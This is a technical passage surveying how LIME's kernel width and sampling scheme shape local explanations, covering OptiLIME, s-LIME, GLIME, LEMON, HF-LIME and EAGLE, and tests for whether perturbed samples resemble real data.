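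They write that every coefficient goes to zero as the kernel width shrinks toward zero. That can't be right for the unpenalized fit, since it contradicts their own result for linear functions. In their general formula, the coefficient of feature $j$ instead approaches the average output when all features are in the instance's bins, minus the average when only feature $j$ has left its bin. Their experiments keep the ridge penalty, which probably causes the zeros in their plots and the zeros users see in practice.

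When each feature is either on or off, the narrow limit gives the leave-one-out score and the wide limit gives the Banzhaf value. The leave-one-out score is the change in output from removing one feature and keeping the rest. The Banzhaf value averages that change over all combinations of the other features. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that each corresponds to a particular weighting kernel, and that LIME's exponential kernel is harder to characterize. An intermediate width gives an unnamed blend of effects.

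Garreau and von Luxburg advise large widths in practice and consider the default satisfactory. Studies of other data types also find wide kernels easier to interpret. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), widening the kernel further hardly changes the explanations of linear models, while the theory becomes unreliable at small widths, perhaps because of the penalty. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that with a wide kernel, a patch's coefficient is proportional to the model's average output when the patch is visible minus its overall average output. A wide kernel produces stable coefficients with a clear meaning, so the advice is good for someone who wants that comparison, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the black box behaves near the instance.

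### OptiLIME's search

Visani and colleagues search for the best kernel width. They expect $R^2$ to fall as the kernel widens, because a line fits a smooth function better over a short stretch. They also expect the coefficients to become more stable, because the samples with non-negligible weight are more spread out. The best compromise is then the widest kernel for which the line still fits well enough.

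The search runs as follows.

1. The user sets a target for $R^2$, such as 0.9.
2. OptiLIME runs LIME at a number of random widths and records the $R^2$ of each surrogate on its weighted samples.
3. It converts each $R^2$ into a score. Below the target, the score is $R^2$ itself. Above the target $\tilde R^2$, it is $2\tilde R^2 - R^2$, so overshooting the target costs as much as falling short.
4. Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the peak of a noisy function with few evaluations, uses the scores so far to pick the next width to try.
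5. After a fixed number of rounds, OptiLIME returns the width with the highest score and reports two stability indices. One checks whether repeated runs select the same features, and the other whether their coefficients are statistically equal.

The folding in step 3 puts the peak exactly where $R^2$ meets the target. Without it, the search would keep moving toward narrower kernels, which fit better.

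The kernel in the paper is $\exp(-D^2/kw)$, so its width $kw$ equals $2\sigma^2$ in the notation used here. The test curve was a polynomial with one feature, fitted to points from $x\sin x + 10$. On this curve, a target of 0.9 gave a $kw$ of about 0.3, or a $\sigma$ of about 0.39. Across all the points of this dataset, smooth curves closely matched the measurements, falling for $R^2$ (average error 0.005) and rising for stability (average error 0.026).

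The larger test uses health records of 14,407 people with 79 features and a boosted-tree model of their risk of death over twenty years. Visani and colleagues explain the model's predictions for two people, with a target of 0.9. One more year of age adds 3.56 points to the predicted risk for a 65-year-old and 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. Reaching the target for the younger person required a narrower kernel, which lowered both stability indices. They attribute this to a more curved risk function around that person. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop.

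The case for using a separate width for each instance is convincing, and Kopper's varying upper limits support it. But two people are too few to show how often the method succeeds, and no one knows the correct coefficients for either.

### Where R² misleads

The parabola shows what a target of 0.9 can accept. For a line fitted there,

$$R^2 = \frac{2m^2}{2m^2 + v},$$

which is 0.29 at width 2, 0.90 at width 0.75 and 0.999 at width 0.1. A search with a target of 0.9 would therefore stop at a width of 0.75 and report a slope of 2.56 where the gradient is 4. The line does fit well, but around 1.28, and the score gives no hint that this is not where the instance lies. The error comes from sampling around the data mean, so a search that changes only the width can reduce it but not remove it.

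At the other extreme, a very narrow kernel gives a misleadingly high score. Kopper points out that when the neighborhood contains little more than the instance itself, many different models fit it extremely well. A linear formula with 20 coefficients can pass exactly through any 20 points in general position, so its $R^2$ is uninformative, even near 1, if the effective sample size is 15.

$R^2$ also does not always fall as the kernel gets wider. In the loan model from the first section, the debt bonus starts 2 thousand dollars away from the applicant and the income bonus starts 10 thousand away. Suppose the analyst samples evenly over a very wide area, so that only the kernel shapes the neighborhood.

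| Kernel width (thousand dollars) | Income coefficient | Debt coefficient | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.013 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.030 | 0.44 |
| 5 | +0.004 | −0.018 | 0.51 |
| 10 | +0.010 | −0.010 | 0.52 |
| 20 | +0.007 | −0.005 | 0.60 |

Here $R^2$ rises each time the kernel widens, because a line fits a single jump better over a wide neighborhood than over a narrow one. OptiLIME would move toward the widest kernel it could try and never reach 0.9. A model with hundreds of small steps looks smoother than this, so the search may work well on many tree ensembles. The user should still check that the search reached its target.

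An explanation can also change while $R^2$ stays constant. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares LIME explanations of one model before and after a controlled change in how a single feature is represented. The attributions change, but the surrogate's $R^2$ stays essentially the same. The experiment varies the representation rather than the width, but $R^2$ has the same weakness in both cases.

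### Plotting coefficients against width

Any single score can mislead, so it is better to examine the coefficients over a range of widths. This takes little extra computation in LIME because the width affects only the weights. The analyst can query the black box once, keep the outputs, and refit the surrogate at fifty widths. Repeating this with a few fresh sets of samples shows how much of the variation in the coefficients is noise. It also helps to plot the effective sample size alongside the coefficients. A common rule of thumb in regression is ten effective samples per coefficient, and the analyst has little reason to trust coefficients at widths where the effective sample size falls well below that.

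The analyst looks for the narrowest range of widths over which the explanation is stable. In the loan table, the sizes of the coefficients never stabilize. The debt coefficient peaks when the width equals the distance to the debt step, then declines. The ranking is steadier, with debt ahead of income at every width up to about 10 thousand dollars and income ahead beyond that. The analyst can therefore report that debt matters more close to the applicant and income matters more farther out, which is more useful than either coefficient from any one width. For the same reason, Kopper's plots of how often each feature makes the top three can be easier to read than plots of the coefficients.

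*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses a single number to measure how sensitive an explanation is to the kernel width. It draws random pairs of widths from a plausible range, divides the change in the coefficients by the difference in width for each pair, and takes the median of these ratios. The user finds the plausible range by trial, so the measure doesn't remove the need to search for a width.

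Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to make the explanation less sensitive to the kernel width. Their surrogate is a Bayesian regression that averages the fitted coefficients with prior values, taken for example from explanations of similar instances or from another explanation method. The prior doesn't depend on the kernel, so the average changes less when the width changes. However, a narrow kernel makes all the weights small, so the prior dominates. The explanation is then stable because it depends little on the black box's behavior near the instance. With a prior of zero, this shrinks the coefficients in the same way as the ridge penalty.

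### Width selection since 2024

No procedure has become standard. Knab and colleagues list several automatic methods besides OptiLIME, including one that adapts the kernel while it trains the surrogate. But *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice as still under discussion, and *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) finds no widely accepted criterion for data whose true structure is unknown. Some studies use a fixed value. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a width of 0.1 and 200 samples.

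The popular median heuristic sets the width to the median distance between pairs of records. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) tests it on a random forest trained on German credit data, with 1,000 records and 20 features. When the width is halved from the median distance, 20% of the LIME coefficients change sign. Some of these coefficients may be near zero and change sign from sampling noise alone, which the comparison can't rule out because it includes no repeat at the same width. The result is still worrying because neither width is extreme. For 20 independent standardized features, the median distance would be about 6.3, and half of that is close to LIME's default of 3.35.

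*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* varies the width from 0.2 to 3.2 times the median distance in a simulation where one feature matters only when another meets a condition. The smaller widths recover this condition more clearly. The heuristic is therefore a reasonable upper end for the range of widths in a plot of coefficients, but a poor final choice for someone who wants local behavior.

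Other recent work tests many widths to compare methods. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces a nonlinear surrogate, HF-LIME, and measures its error at widths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 4 and at LIME's default. HF-LIME has the lowest error at every width, on average 64.8% below LIME's. The paper also argues that the default isn't truly local because it exceeds 1 when there are two or more features. The conclusion is fair, but the reason is weak because typical distances also grow with the number of features.

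*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with linear surrogates that must satisfy a constraint LIME ignores. LIME's error is roughly 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the constrained surrogates, across neighborhoods ranging from one that covers the whole input space to one that changes about one feature in seven. The constrained surrogates do better with 100 samples than LIME does with 100,000. In these tests, neither a better width nor more data would have made LIME match the constrained surrogates.

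*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) takes a local surrogate and searches for a box, defined by an interval for each feature, inside which the surrogate's predictions are guaranteed to match the black-box model's. The loan applicant would receive a formula and the range of incomes and debts for which it holds, and would not have to interpret a kernel width. A misleading surrogate gets a much smaller box, so a small box is a warning. The analyst still has to choose a neighborhood to produce the surrogate.

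## Sampling close to the instance instead of reweighting

LIME draws its samples first and then weights them with a kernel. If the kernel is narrow, most samples get almost no weight. Gaudel and colleagues turned off LIME's binning and explained a random forest trained on a standard wine dataset. At a kernel width of 0.1, all the coefficients were zero, and a plot of the weights showed nearly all the weight on the instance itself.

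This result is predictable. The wine data have 13 features, and even for a wine that is average in all of them, the nearest of 5,000 samples typically lies about 1.4 standard deviations away, which gives it a weight below $10^{-40}$. The instance, which LIME always includes as its first sample, has a weight of 1. One point can't determine a slope, so the ridge penalty pulls every slope to zero. The alternative is to draw the samples from the wanted neighborhood and weight them equally.

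### How s-LIME draws its samples

Gaudel and colleagues call their version s-LIME, for "smoothed LIME". For a table it works as follows.

1. The analyst chooses a width $\sigma$.
2. s-LIME makes each perturbation by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of the instance. This only makes sense if the features share a scale.
3. It queries the black box at these points.
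4. It fits a linear formula by least squares, with equal weights and at most $k$ nonzero coefficients.

For images and time series, s-LIME scales parts of the input down instead of removing them entirely. It multiplies each image patch by a random number between $1-\sigma$ and 1, so at $\sigma = 0.1$ no patch loses more than a tenth of its brightness, whereas the smallest change LIME can make is to hide a whole patch. Gaudel and colleagues exclude text because a word can't be partly present.

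In theory, direct sampling needn't change the explanation, because the expected loss depends only on the product of sampling density and kernel weight. Gaudel and colleagues' lemma applies this to LIME's on-off rows. If s-LIME draws each row with a probability proportional to LIME's own probability for that row times its kernel weight, both procedures have the same target surrogate. However, a picture with 50 patches has about $10^{15}$ possible rows, too many to store a probability for each, so sampling this way is practical only if the distribution has a simple form.

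With a finite number of samples, the two procedures differ because reweighting uses most of its queries on points that end up with almost no weight. The parabola $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 2$ shows how large the difference can be. The table compares the two procedures with 5,000 samples at width 0.1, on the smooth and bumpy curves from the previous section.

| Where the samples come from | Effective samples | Slope with LIME's ridge penalty | Spread between runs, bumpy $f$ |
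|---|---|---|---|
| The data distribution, then weighted | 98 | 1.60 | 0.36 |
| The effective neighborhood itself | 5,000 | 3.88 | 0.07 |
| A bell curve centered on $x = 2$ | 5,000 | 3.92 | 0.07 |

The first two rows both target a slope of 3.96. Reweighting misses it by more than half, while direct sampling comes within 2%. The last row shows s-LIME, which ignores the data distribution, so its neighborhood is not shifted toward the data mean, and without a penalty its expected slope is exactly 4.

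Reweighting's one remaining advantage is that a plot of coefficients against width needs only one set of queries, whereas direct sampling needs new queries for each width. This hardly matters unless queries are slow or limited, in which case direct sampling has to be restricted to a few well-spaced widths.

### What the coefficients mean at each width

Gaussian samples centered on the instance give the coefficients an exact meaning at every width. Write a sample as $x + u$. The least-squares coefficient of feature $j$ is the covariance of $u_j$ with the output, divided by $\sigma^2$. The density $p$ of the noise satisfies $u_j\,p(u) = -\sigma^2\,\partial p/\partial u_j$, and integration by parts then gives

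$$\beta_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_j\, f(x+u)\bigr]}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x+u)\right].$$

The surrogate's coefficient is the average slope of the black box over the neighborhood. SmoothGrad, a method for neural networks, computes the same average from the network's gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) analyzes SmoothGrad alongside C-LIME, a variant of LIME that fits least squares to outputs at Gaussian samples around the instance. The surrogate doesn't need gradients, so it can be used on a black box.

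As $\sigma$ shrinks, the average slope approaches the gradient at the instance. For this limit, Gaudel and colleagues assume that the black box is differentiable there and that the surrogate may use all the features.

For images, s-LIME fades patches toward black, so the limit is the gradient with respect to each patch's brightness. A patch that is already black doesn't change when faded, so its coefficient is zero even if the classifier relies on that patch being black.

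### Results on smooth models

Gaudel and colleagues compared s-LIME with LIME on two tabular datasets, including Compas (records of criminal defendants), two image datasets, and two time-series datasets, including StarlightCurves (the brightness of stars over time). For each combination of dataset, black box and explainer, they tried a range of widths and kept the one with the highest average $R^2$.

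| Data | Black box | $R^2$, s-LIME | $R^2$, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Compas | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Diabetes | Neural network | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| StarlightCurves | ResNet, a deep network | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 images | AlexNet | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| MNIST digits | VGG16 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Diabetes | Random forest | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Compas | Random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |

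The gap between 1.00 and 0.42 overstates the improvement. Gaudel and colleagues appear to score each surrogate on its own neighborhood, and they chose the widths using the same test instances on which they report results. s-LIME can shrink its neighborhood until any smooth function is nearly linear within it, so the theory guarantees an $R^2$ near 1 for logistic regression.

Comparing the explanations with the features a logistic regression model is known to use is a more convincing test because it doesn't depend on the neighborhood. On Compas, s-LIME's explanations included all of those features and no others, while LIME's had recall and precision of 0.52. On Diabetes, the figures were 1.00 and 0.88.

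The best width differed between instances, even when the model was the same. For three light curves explained on the same ResNet, $R^2$ peaked at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, the largest 200 times the smallest. For a logistic regression on the same data, the same widths worked for every instance. Direct sampling makes narrow widths usable, but the user still has to choose one, and for a complicated model a single width for the whole dataset will be wrong for many instances.

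Gaudel and colleagues recommend choosing the width by $R^2$, because the explanations identified the largest number of truly important segments at the widths where $R^2$ was highest. In the parabola example from the previous section, $R^2$ was good even though the slope was 2.56 instead of 4, but that error came from fitting around the wrong center, which s-LIME avoids. For smooth models and centered samples, $R^2$ is a reasonable guide.

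### Random forests and other staircases

The last two rows of the table show the main failure of close sampling. A random forest's output is constant between its steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a surrogate that recovers the gradient returns zeros. Results for single decision trees are similar, with $R^2$ values of 0.46 for both explainers on Diabetes, and 0.34 for s-LIME and 0.36 for LIME on Compas.

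The loan applicant's debt of 20 thousand dollars is 2 thousand above the step that raises the approval probability by 0.25. If the analyst samples around the applicant with $\sigma$ equal to 500 dollars, a sample must fall at least four standard deviations below the applicant's debt to cross the step. With 5,000 samples, at least one crosses in about 15% of runs. In the other 85%, both coefficients are exactly zero.

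These zeros have a different cause from those on the wine data, where LIME had no usable samples. Here the analyst has 5,000 usable samples, but the loan model returns 0.30 for all of them, and the surrogate matches that output perfectly. More samples or a weaker penalty would have helped on the wine data, but here the analyst has to widen the neighborhood until it contains a step in the model's output. Gaudel and colleagues suggest either doing that or switching to a rule-based surrogate.

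For a step, the average slope equals the height of the jump times the density of samples at the jump. The coefficient's size therefore depends heavily on $\sigma$, even when its sign does not. When explaining a forest, an analyst should report the sign and the width at which a feature first gets a coefficient, and not read the coefficient as a rate of change.

### GLIME and the stability of image explanations

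Tan and colleagues give the name GLIME to a whole family of explainers that differ in their sampling distributions. One member, GLIME-Binomial, is LIME for images with the kernel folded into the sampling. If the squared distance is the number of hidden patches, the unwieldy distribution over $10^{15}$ rows reduces to a separate coin toss for each patch, which stays visible with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

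(Tan and colleagues leave the 2 out of the kernel.) They prove that LIME and GLIME-Binomial converge to the same explanation and give a sufficient number of samples for each. With $d$ patches, LIME's number contains the factor $2^{8d}$, while GLIME-Binomial's grows only as $d^5$. They conclude that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster. But both numbers are upper bounds on the samples needed, and LIME's must be very loose, since $2^{8d}$ is about $10^{48}$ for 20 patches. GLIME-Binomial does converge faster, as the parabola shows, but the theorems don't establish how much faster.

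In the main experiment, Tan and colleagues explained a ResNet18 classifier on 100 ImageNet photographs, repeating each explanation with ten random seeds. They measured stability with the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches that two top-20 lists share divided by the number in either list. At $\sigma = 0.25$, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME-Binomial was stable with 200 to 400.

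This result is weaker because the experiment does not test LIME's default kernel. The width of 0.25 is the default for cosine distance, but Tan and colleagues kept it when they switched to Euclidean distance. For a picture with half of its 20 patches hidden, the switch lowers the weight from 0.50 to about $10^{-70}$. The instability they found is real, but it occurs with a kernel far narrower than the one most users run.

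Second, GLIME-Binomial's samples hardly vary at that width. By the formula above, the chance of hiding any one patch is about one in nine million. For a picture with 50 patches, about 99 of 100 runs with 2,048 samples would contain only copies of the original. An explanation fitted to identical images is perfectly repeatable but uninformative. The scores are consistent with this. With 1,024 samples, GLIME-Binomial's Jaccard index is 0.998 at $\sigma = 0.25$, but 0.77 at 0.5 and 0.66 at 5, where about half the patches disappear. *Is this the Right Neighborhood?* makes the general point that stable explanations may still misrepresent the model around the input.

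GLIME-Gauss, another member of the family, looks more useful. It adds Gaussian noise to the instance instead of hiding patches, and its Jaccard index stays near 0.91 at every width. Unlike LIME, it also needs no replacement color. When Tan and colleagues tried six replacements in LIME, including black, white and the patch's average, the explanations often differed in which patch was most important.

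GLIME's results on tabular data are less favorable. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) compared the top five features across repeated runs of nine explainers. On random forests trained on four tabular datasets, GLIME was less stable than LIME every time, scoring 0.64 against 0.77 on Compas, for example. On ImageNet it was the most stable explainer, at 0.92 against LIME's 0.70. A likely reason is that a forest's predictions change in steps, and samples drawn closer to the instance cross fewer of them. The feature ranking then depends more on which samples happen to cross a step.

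### Most of a ball lies near its surface

"Close to the instance" suggests a cloud of points that is densest near the middle. In a table with many features, samples rarely look like that. The volume of a ball with radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions is proportional to $r^d$, so if an analyst samples evenly inside a ball of radius $R$, the share of samples within distance $r$ is

$$\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^d.$$

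When samples are drawn uniformly from a ball around the instance, the share that lies within half the radius falls from a quarter with two features to 0.1% with ten. With ten features, half of the samples lie in the outermost 7% of the radius, so the surrogate is fitted almost entirely to a shell around the instance.

LEMON, a method from 2023, samples from such balls. As *Beyond Linear Surrogates* describes the procedure, it draws a vector of standard Gaussian numbers and divides it by its length, which gives a random direction. It then draws a distance, multiplies the two and adds the result to the instance. For even coverage of the ball, the distance is $R\,u^{1/d}$, with $u$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. For a kernel $K$, LEMON draws the distance from the cumulative distribution

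$$F(r) = \frac{\int_0^r K(s)\,s^{d-1}\,ds}{\int_0^{r_{\max}} K(s)\,s^{d-1}\,ds},$$

where $s^{d-1}$ accounts for the room available at distance $s$. With LIME's Gaussian kernel, the cutoff $r_{\max}$ leaves out the farthest 0.1% of samples. Apart from that cutoff, LEMON then draws exactly what s-LIME and GLIME-Gauss draw on a table, Gaussian noise around the instance.

Radius and width behave differently as features are added. In a ball of radius 5 thousand dollars around the loan applicant, 25% of the samples cross the debt step when income and debt are the only features. With eight more features on the same scale, only 9% do, because each sample's distance from the applicant is now shared among ten features. With a fixed Gaussian width $\sigma$, each feature keeps its spread, but the samples move outward as features are added, to a typical distance of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features.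 This probably explains why Tan and colleagues found that surrogates matched the black box best at radii larger than $\sigma$. An analyst who reports a neighborhood's size should therefore say whether it is a radius or a width.

### Better sampling or a better surrogate

LEMON keeps LIME's linear surrogate, but *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) combines LEMON's sampling with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). A MARS model is a sum of hinge functions such as $\max(0, x-t)$, which are flat on one side of a knot $t$ and rise on the other. The algorithm first adds hinges that improve the fit, then prunes those that contribute little. The method, later renamed HF-LIME, can therefore fit nonlinear behavior that a linear surrogate can't.

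Comparing all three methods separates the effect of the samples from the effect of the surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports the root mean squared error for five datasets, three kinds of black box and six widths. On average, LEMON's error is 47% below LIME's, and HF-LIME's is 32% below LEMON's. LEMON has the lowest error in two of the 90 comparisons.

The gain from sampling close to the instance is clearest at narrow widths. For a random forest on the wine data at width 0.1, the error is 0.041 with LIME, 0.018 with LEMON, and 0.005 with HF-LIME. At wide settings the comparison is less fair to LIME, because the test points come from the distribution that LEMON and HF-LIME train on. At LIME's default width for 13 features, those points have a spread of 2.7 standard deviations in each feature. LIME's effective neighborhood, without binning, has a spread of only 0.94, so LIME is judged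 mostly on points outside the region it was fitted to.

A low error can also come from a region where the classifier's output barely changes. For a naive Bayes classifier on the breast cancer data, LEMON's error is 0.105 at width 0.5 but 0.001 at the default width of 4.2. Linear formulas don't usually fit better over a larger region, so most likely nearly all the samples at the default width lie so far from real patients that the classifier gives them the same probability, which a constant can match.

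HF-LIME's extra accuracy makes its explanations harder to summarize. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* treats each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and aggregates the hinges that involve the same feature. If aggregating means adding, the total can be badly misleading. For example, a straight line with slope 2 can be written as $2\max(0, x-t) - 2\max(0, t-x)$, whose coefficients add up to zero. An analyst who uses MARS should report the slope on each side of the nearest knot.

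### Choosing the most informative perturbations

All of these methods draw samples at random. Chugh and colleagues choose them instead, with an algorithm called EAGLE. Its surrogate is a Bayesian linear regression, which keeps track of how uncertain each coefficient still is. A matrix $V$ records this uncertainty, and each candidate perturbation gets the score

$$\pi_x(z)\; z^\top V z .$$

The second factor is large where the surrogate's output is still uncertain, and the kernel weight is larger for candidates closer to the instance. Chugh and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring candidate is expected to reduce uncertainty about the coefficients the most. In their experiments, EAGLE starts with 10 random perturbations, then repeatedly scores a pool of 1,000 candidates and queries the best 10 until it has used 500 queries.

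BayesLIME, an earlier method, also picks uncertain candidates but ignores their distance from the instance. EAGLE needs 22% to 38% fewer queries to reduce uncertainty as much as BayesLIME does with 500. It is also more stable than LIME on all six datasets. On the Adult census data, for instance, the overlap of the top five features is 0.82, compared with 0.67 for LIME.

These scores measure how firmly the surrogate's coefficients are determined, not how well the surrogate matches the black box. The uncertainty measure improves even if the analyst only strengthens the prior. $V$ depends on where the samples lie and not on the black box's outputs, so EAGLE could choose all 500 perturbations before querying it. EAGLE therefore can't detect the debt step in the loan model and sample more heavily there.

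The guarantees assume that the black box is linear apart from random noise. If it is curved, the choice of samples affects the answer, because selecting candidates changes the sampling density and therefore the effective neighborhood. When positions are measured from the instance and all directions are still equally uncertain, the score is highest $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ from the instance. Chugh and colleagues use LIME's default width, which puts that distance at about 3.4 standard deviations for ten features.

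EAGLE also takes time to choose its perturbations. With 500 queries to a random forest on Compas, an explanation takes 8.2 seconds, against 0.11 for LIME. At LIME's speed, 8.2 seconds is enough time for about 36,000 random samples. Choosing perturbations this carefully is worthwhile when each query costs money or takes seconds, as with a vendor's scoring service. For a model on the analyst's own computer, drawing more random samples around the instance is simpler, and the analyst still knows what neighborhood they came from.

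## Deciding whether samples must resemble real data

Samples centered on the instance may still be inputs that could not exist. LIME and s-LIME perturb each feature separately, so they ignore dependencies between features. The alternative is to sample in a way that preserves those dependencies. Researchers disagree about whether this is an improvement, largely because the two kinds of samples are useful for answering different questions.

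### How independent draws leave the manifold

At a bank that sets credit limits mostly by income, the two features might have a correlation of 0.9. If both are standardized, each coordinate of the point (1.5, −1.5) is ordinary, since about 13% of customers lie at least that far from the mean on each feature. But the combination describes a high earner with a very low limit, which almost never happens, because the difference between the two features has a standard deviation of only 0.45 and at this point the difference is 3.

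The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a point is once the correlation $\rho$ is taken into account:

$$D_M^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

If the data follow a bell curve, 99% of real records score below 9.21 and lie inside a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. The point (1.5, 1.5) scores 2.4, while (1.5, −1.5) scores 45, which only about one real record in six billion would reach.

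When an analyst draws the two features independently, 35% of the samples fall outside the ellipse. The share falls as the correlation weakens, to 11% at 0.7 and 4% at 0.5. But most tables have more than one pair of correlated features. With five separate pairs like the first, 89% of independent samples fall outside at least one ellipse, compared with 5% of real records.

*Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 24-year-old customer with a high-school education. LIME identifies education as the main reason, but some of the samples it used describe a 24-year-old with a PhD, because LIME changed the education level but not the age.

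A narrow neighborhood around a typical instance stays close to the manifold even if the sampler ignores the correlation. If the analyst adds independent noise to both features of the instance (1.5, 1.5), 45% of the samples fall outside the ellipse when the standard deviation is 1, but fewer than 1% do when it is 0.3. The exception is an exact constraint, such as a column that always equals the sum of two others, which any amount of independent noise breaks.

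### Three checks for unrealistic samples

The most informative check is to train a classifier to tell real rows from perturbed ones. The analyst mixes equal numbers of both, holds some back, and measures how often the classifier labels the held-back rows correctly. An accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference. For the pair of features above, even the best possible classifier would reach only 76%, because many independent draws happen to be realistic. Logistic regression on the raw columns would score about 50% here, because both sets have the same column averages and differ only in how the columns are related, which a random forest or boosted trees can detect.

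A two-sample test asks whether two sets of rows plausibly come from the same distribution. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It looks for the function, within a chosen class, whose average differs most between the two sets. In practice, the analyst picks a similarity function $k$, which is near 1 for rows that are close together and near 0 for rows that are far apart, and computes

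$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are real rows and $z$ and $z'$ are perturbed ones. If the two distributions are the same, rows are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero. For the correlated pair and a Gaussian similarity of width 1, the three averages are 0.417, 0.333 and 0.349, which gives 0.051. To judge whether such a value could be chance, the analyst shuffles the labels "real" and "perturbed" many times and checks how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

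The third check is to plot the real records and the samples along two of the directions in which the data vary most, found by principal component analysis, and see whether the two sets overlap. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) does this for the Compas data and finds that samples from one common explainer resemble the real records less than samples from a trained generator do.

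These plots usually show the first two components, which can hide a correlation missing from the samples. A strong correlation means real data hardly vary in some direction, and that direction is among the last components. In the example, independent samples have about half the variance of real data along the diagonal but ten times the variance perpendicular to it. An analyst who suspects a missing correlation should therefore plot the last components as well.

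All three checks need a suitable set of real rows. If the perturbations lie close to one instance and the real rows come from the whole table, the classifier and the MMD will detect a difference even if every perturbation is realistic. Comparing the perturbations with real rows near the instance is fairer. If there are too few of those, the analyst can estimate the density of the real data and count the perturbations whose estimated density is lower than that of 99% of real rows. The ellipse does this for bell-shaped data.

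### Data and label shift in LIME

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, ran two-sample tests on LIME's perturbations for text and images. Their two tasks, both from the original LIME paper, were separating newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity and recognizing objects in photographs.

For each of 717 test posts, they used an MMD test at the 5% level to compare $n$ of LIME's perturbations with the $n$ most similar training posts. They then ran the same test on the black box's outputs for the two sets. They called a difference between the inputs "data shift" and a difference between the outputs "label shift". For photographs, finding the nearest training images would have taken too long, so they used random images from the class the model had predicted.

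| Task | Samples in each set | Tests that found data shift | Tests that found label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 417 of 717 | 239 of 717 |
| Text | 20 | 717 of 717 | 515 of 717 |
| Text | 100 | 717 of 717 | 716 of 717 |
| Images | 20 | 188 of 188 | 188 of 188 |

The results for 20 or more samples are believable, but the ones for very small samples are not. The acceptance threshold that Rahnama and Boström quote is

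$$\sqrt{\frac{2K}{m}}\left(1+\sqrt{2\log\frac{1}{\alpha}}\right),$$

where $K$ is the largest value the similarity function can take, $m$ is the number of samples and $\alpha$ is 0.05. If similarities can't be negative, the MMD can never exceed $\sqrt{2K}$, so this threshold cannot reject anything with fewer than 12 samples. The 417 rejections with two samples must come from some other calculation. The reported MMD for text also climbs from 0.42 with two samples to 87 with 500, though a distance between distributions should not grow steadily with the number of samples. The numbers of rejections at larger sizes are more useful than the MMD values.

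The tests' rejections are also unsurprising, because LIME's samples contain only words from the original post, whereas the neighboring posts contain others. Given enough samples, any local sampler of this kind would fail the test. The label shift is more informative because it shows that the black box's outputs on the perturbations differ from its outputs on similar real posts.

The evidence linking shift to fidelity is mixed. Rahnama and Boström score fidelity as $1/(1+|f-g|)$ and find low values on both tasks, with lower values for images, where the shift was also larger. But they report a negative correlation between shift and fidelity only in some cases. There is no reason to expect a strong correlation, because a surrogate can match the black box perfectly on samples that could never occur, and low fidelity can also come from a surrogate that is too simple, as Knab and colleagues point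 out. A good fidelity score on the perturbations therefore does not show whether they are realistic.

Later work also suggests that LIME's samples are unrealistic, but it does not settle how much harm the shift does. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) found that a model classifying 100,000 of LIME's partly grayed-out photographs was strongly biased toward jigsaw puzzles and mazes. For tables, Cinquini and Guidotti report that a generator that follows causal links produced more plausible samples than LIME on five datasets of continuous measurements.

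### Why unrealistic samples can mislead

The black box was trained and tested only on real data, so its outputs for unrealistic inputs depend on how that type of model happens to extrapolate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this "extrapolation, not interpretation".

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) show how this happens in a random forest. They generated 200 points with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, correlated at 0.9. The target was $x_1$ plus a little noise, so $x_2$ had no influence on it. They trained a forest on these points and repeated the simulation 100 times. The forest's output depended almost entirely on $x_1$ where there was data, but it depended on both features in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low.

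This happens because the two features rise together, so a tree can separate high targets from low ones by splitting on either. Both splits work equally well on real data, but they lead to different predictions in the corners that contain no data. When $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, a tree that split on $x_1$ predicts a high value, a tree that split on $x_2$ predicts a low one, and the forest averages them. A surrogate fitted to many samples from those corners will give $x_2$ a sizable coefficient, even though $x_2$ barely affects the forest's predictions for real cases.

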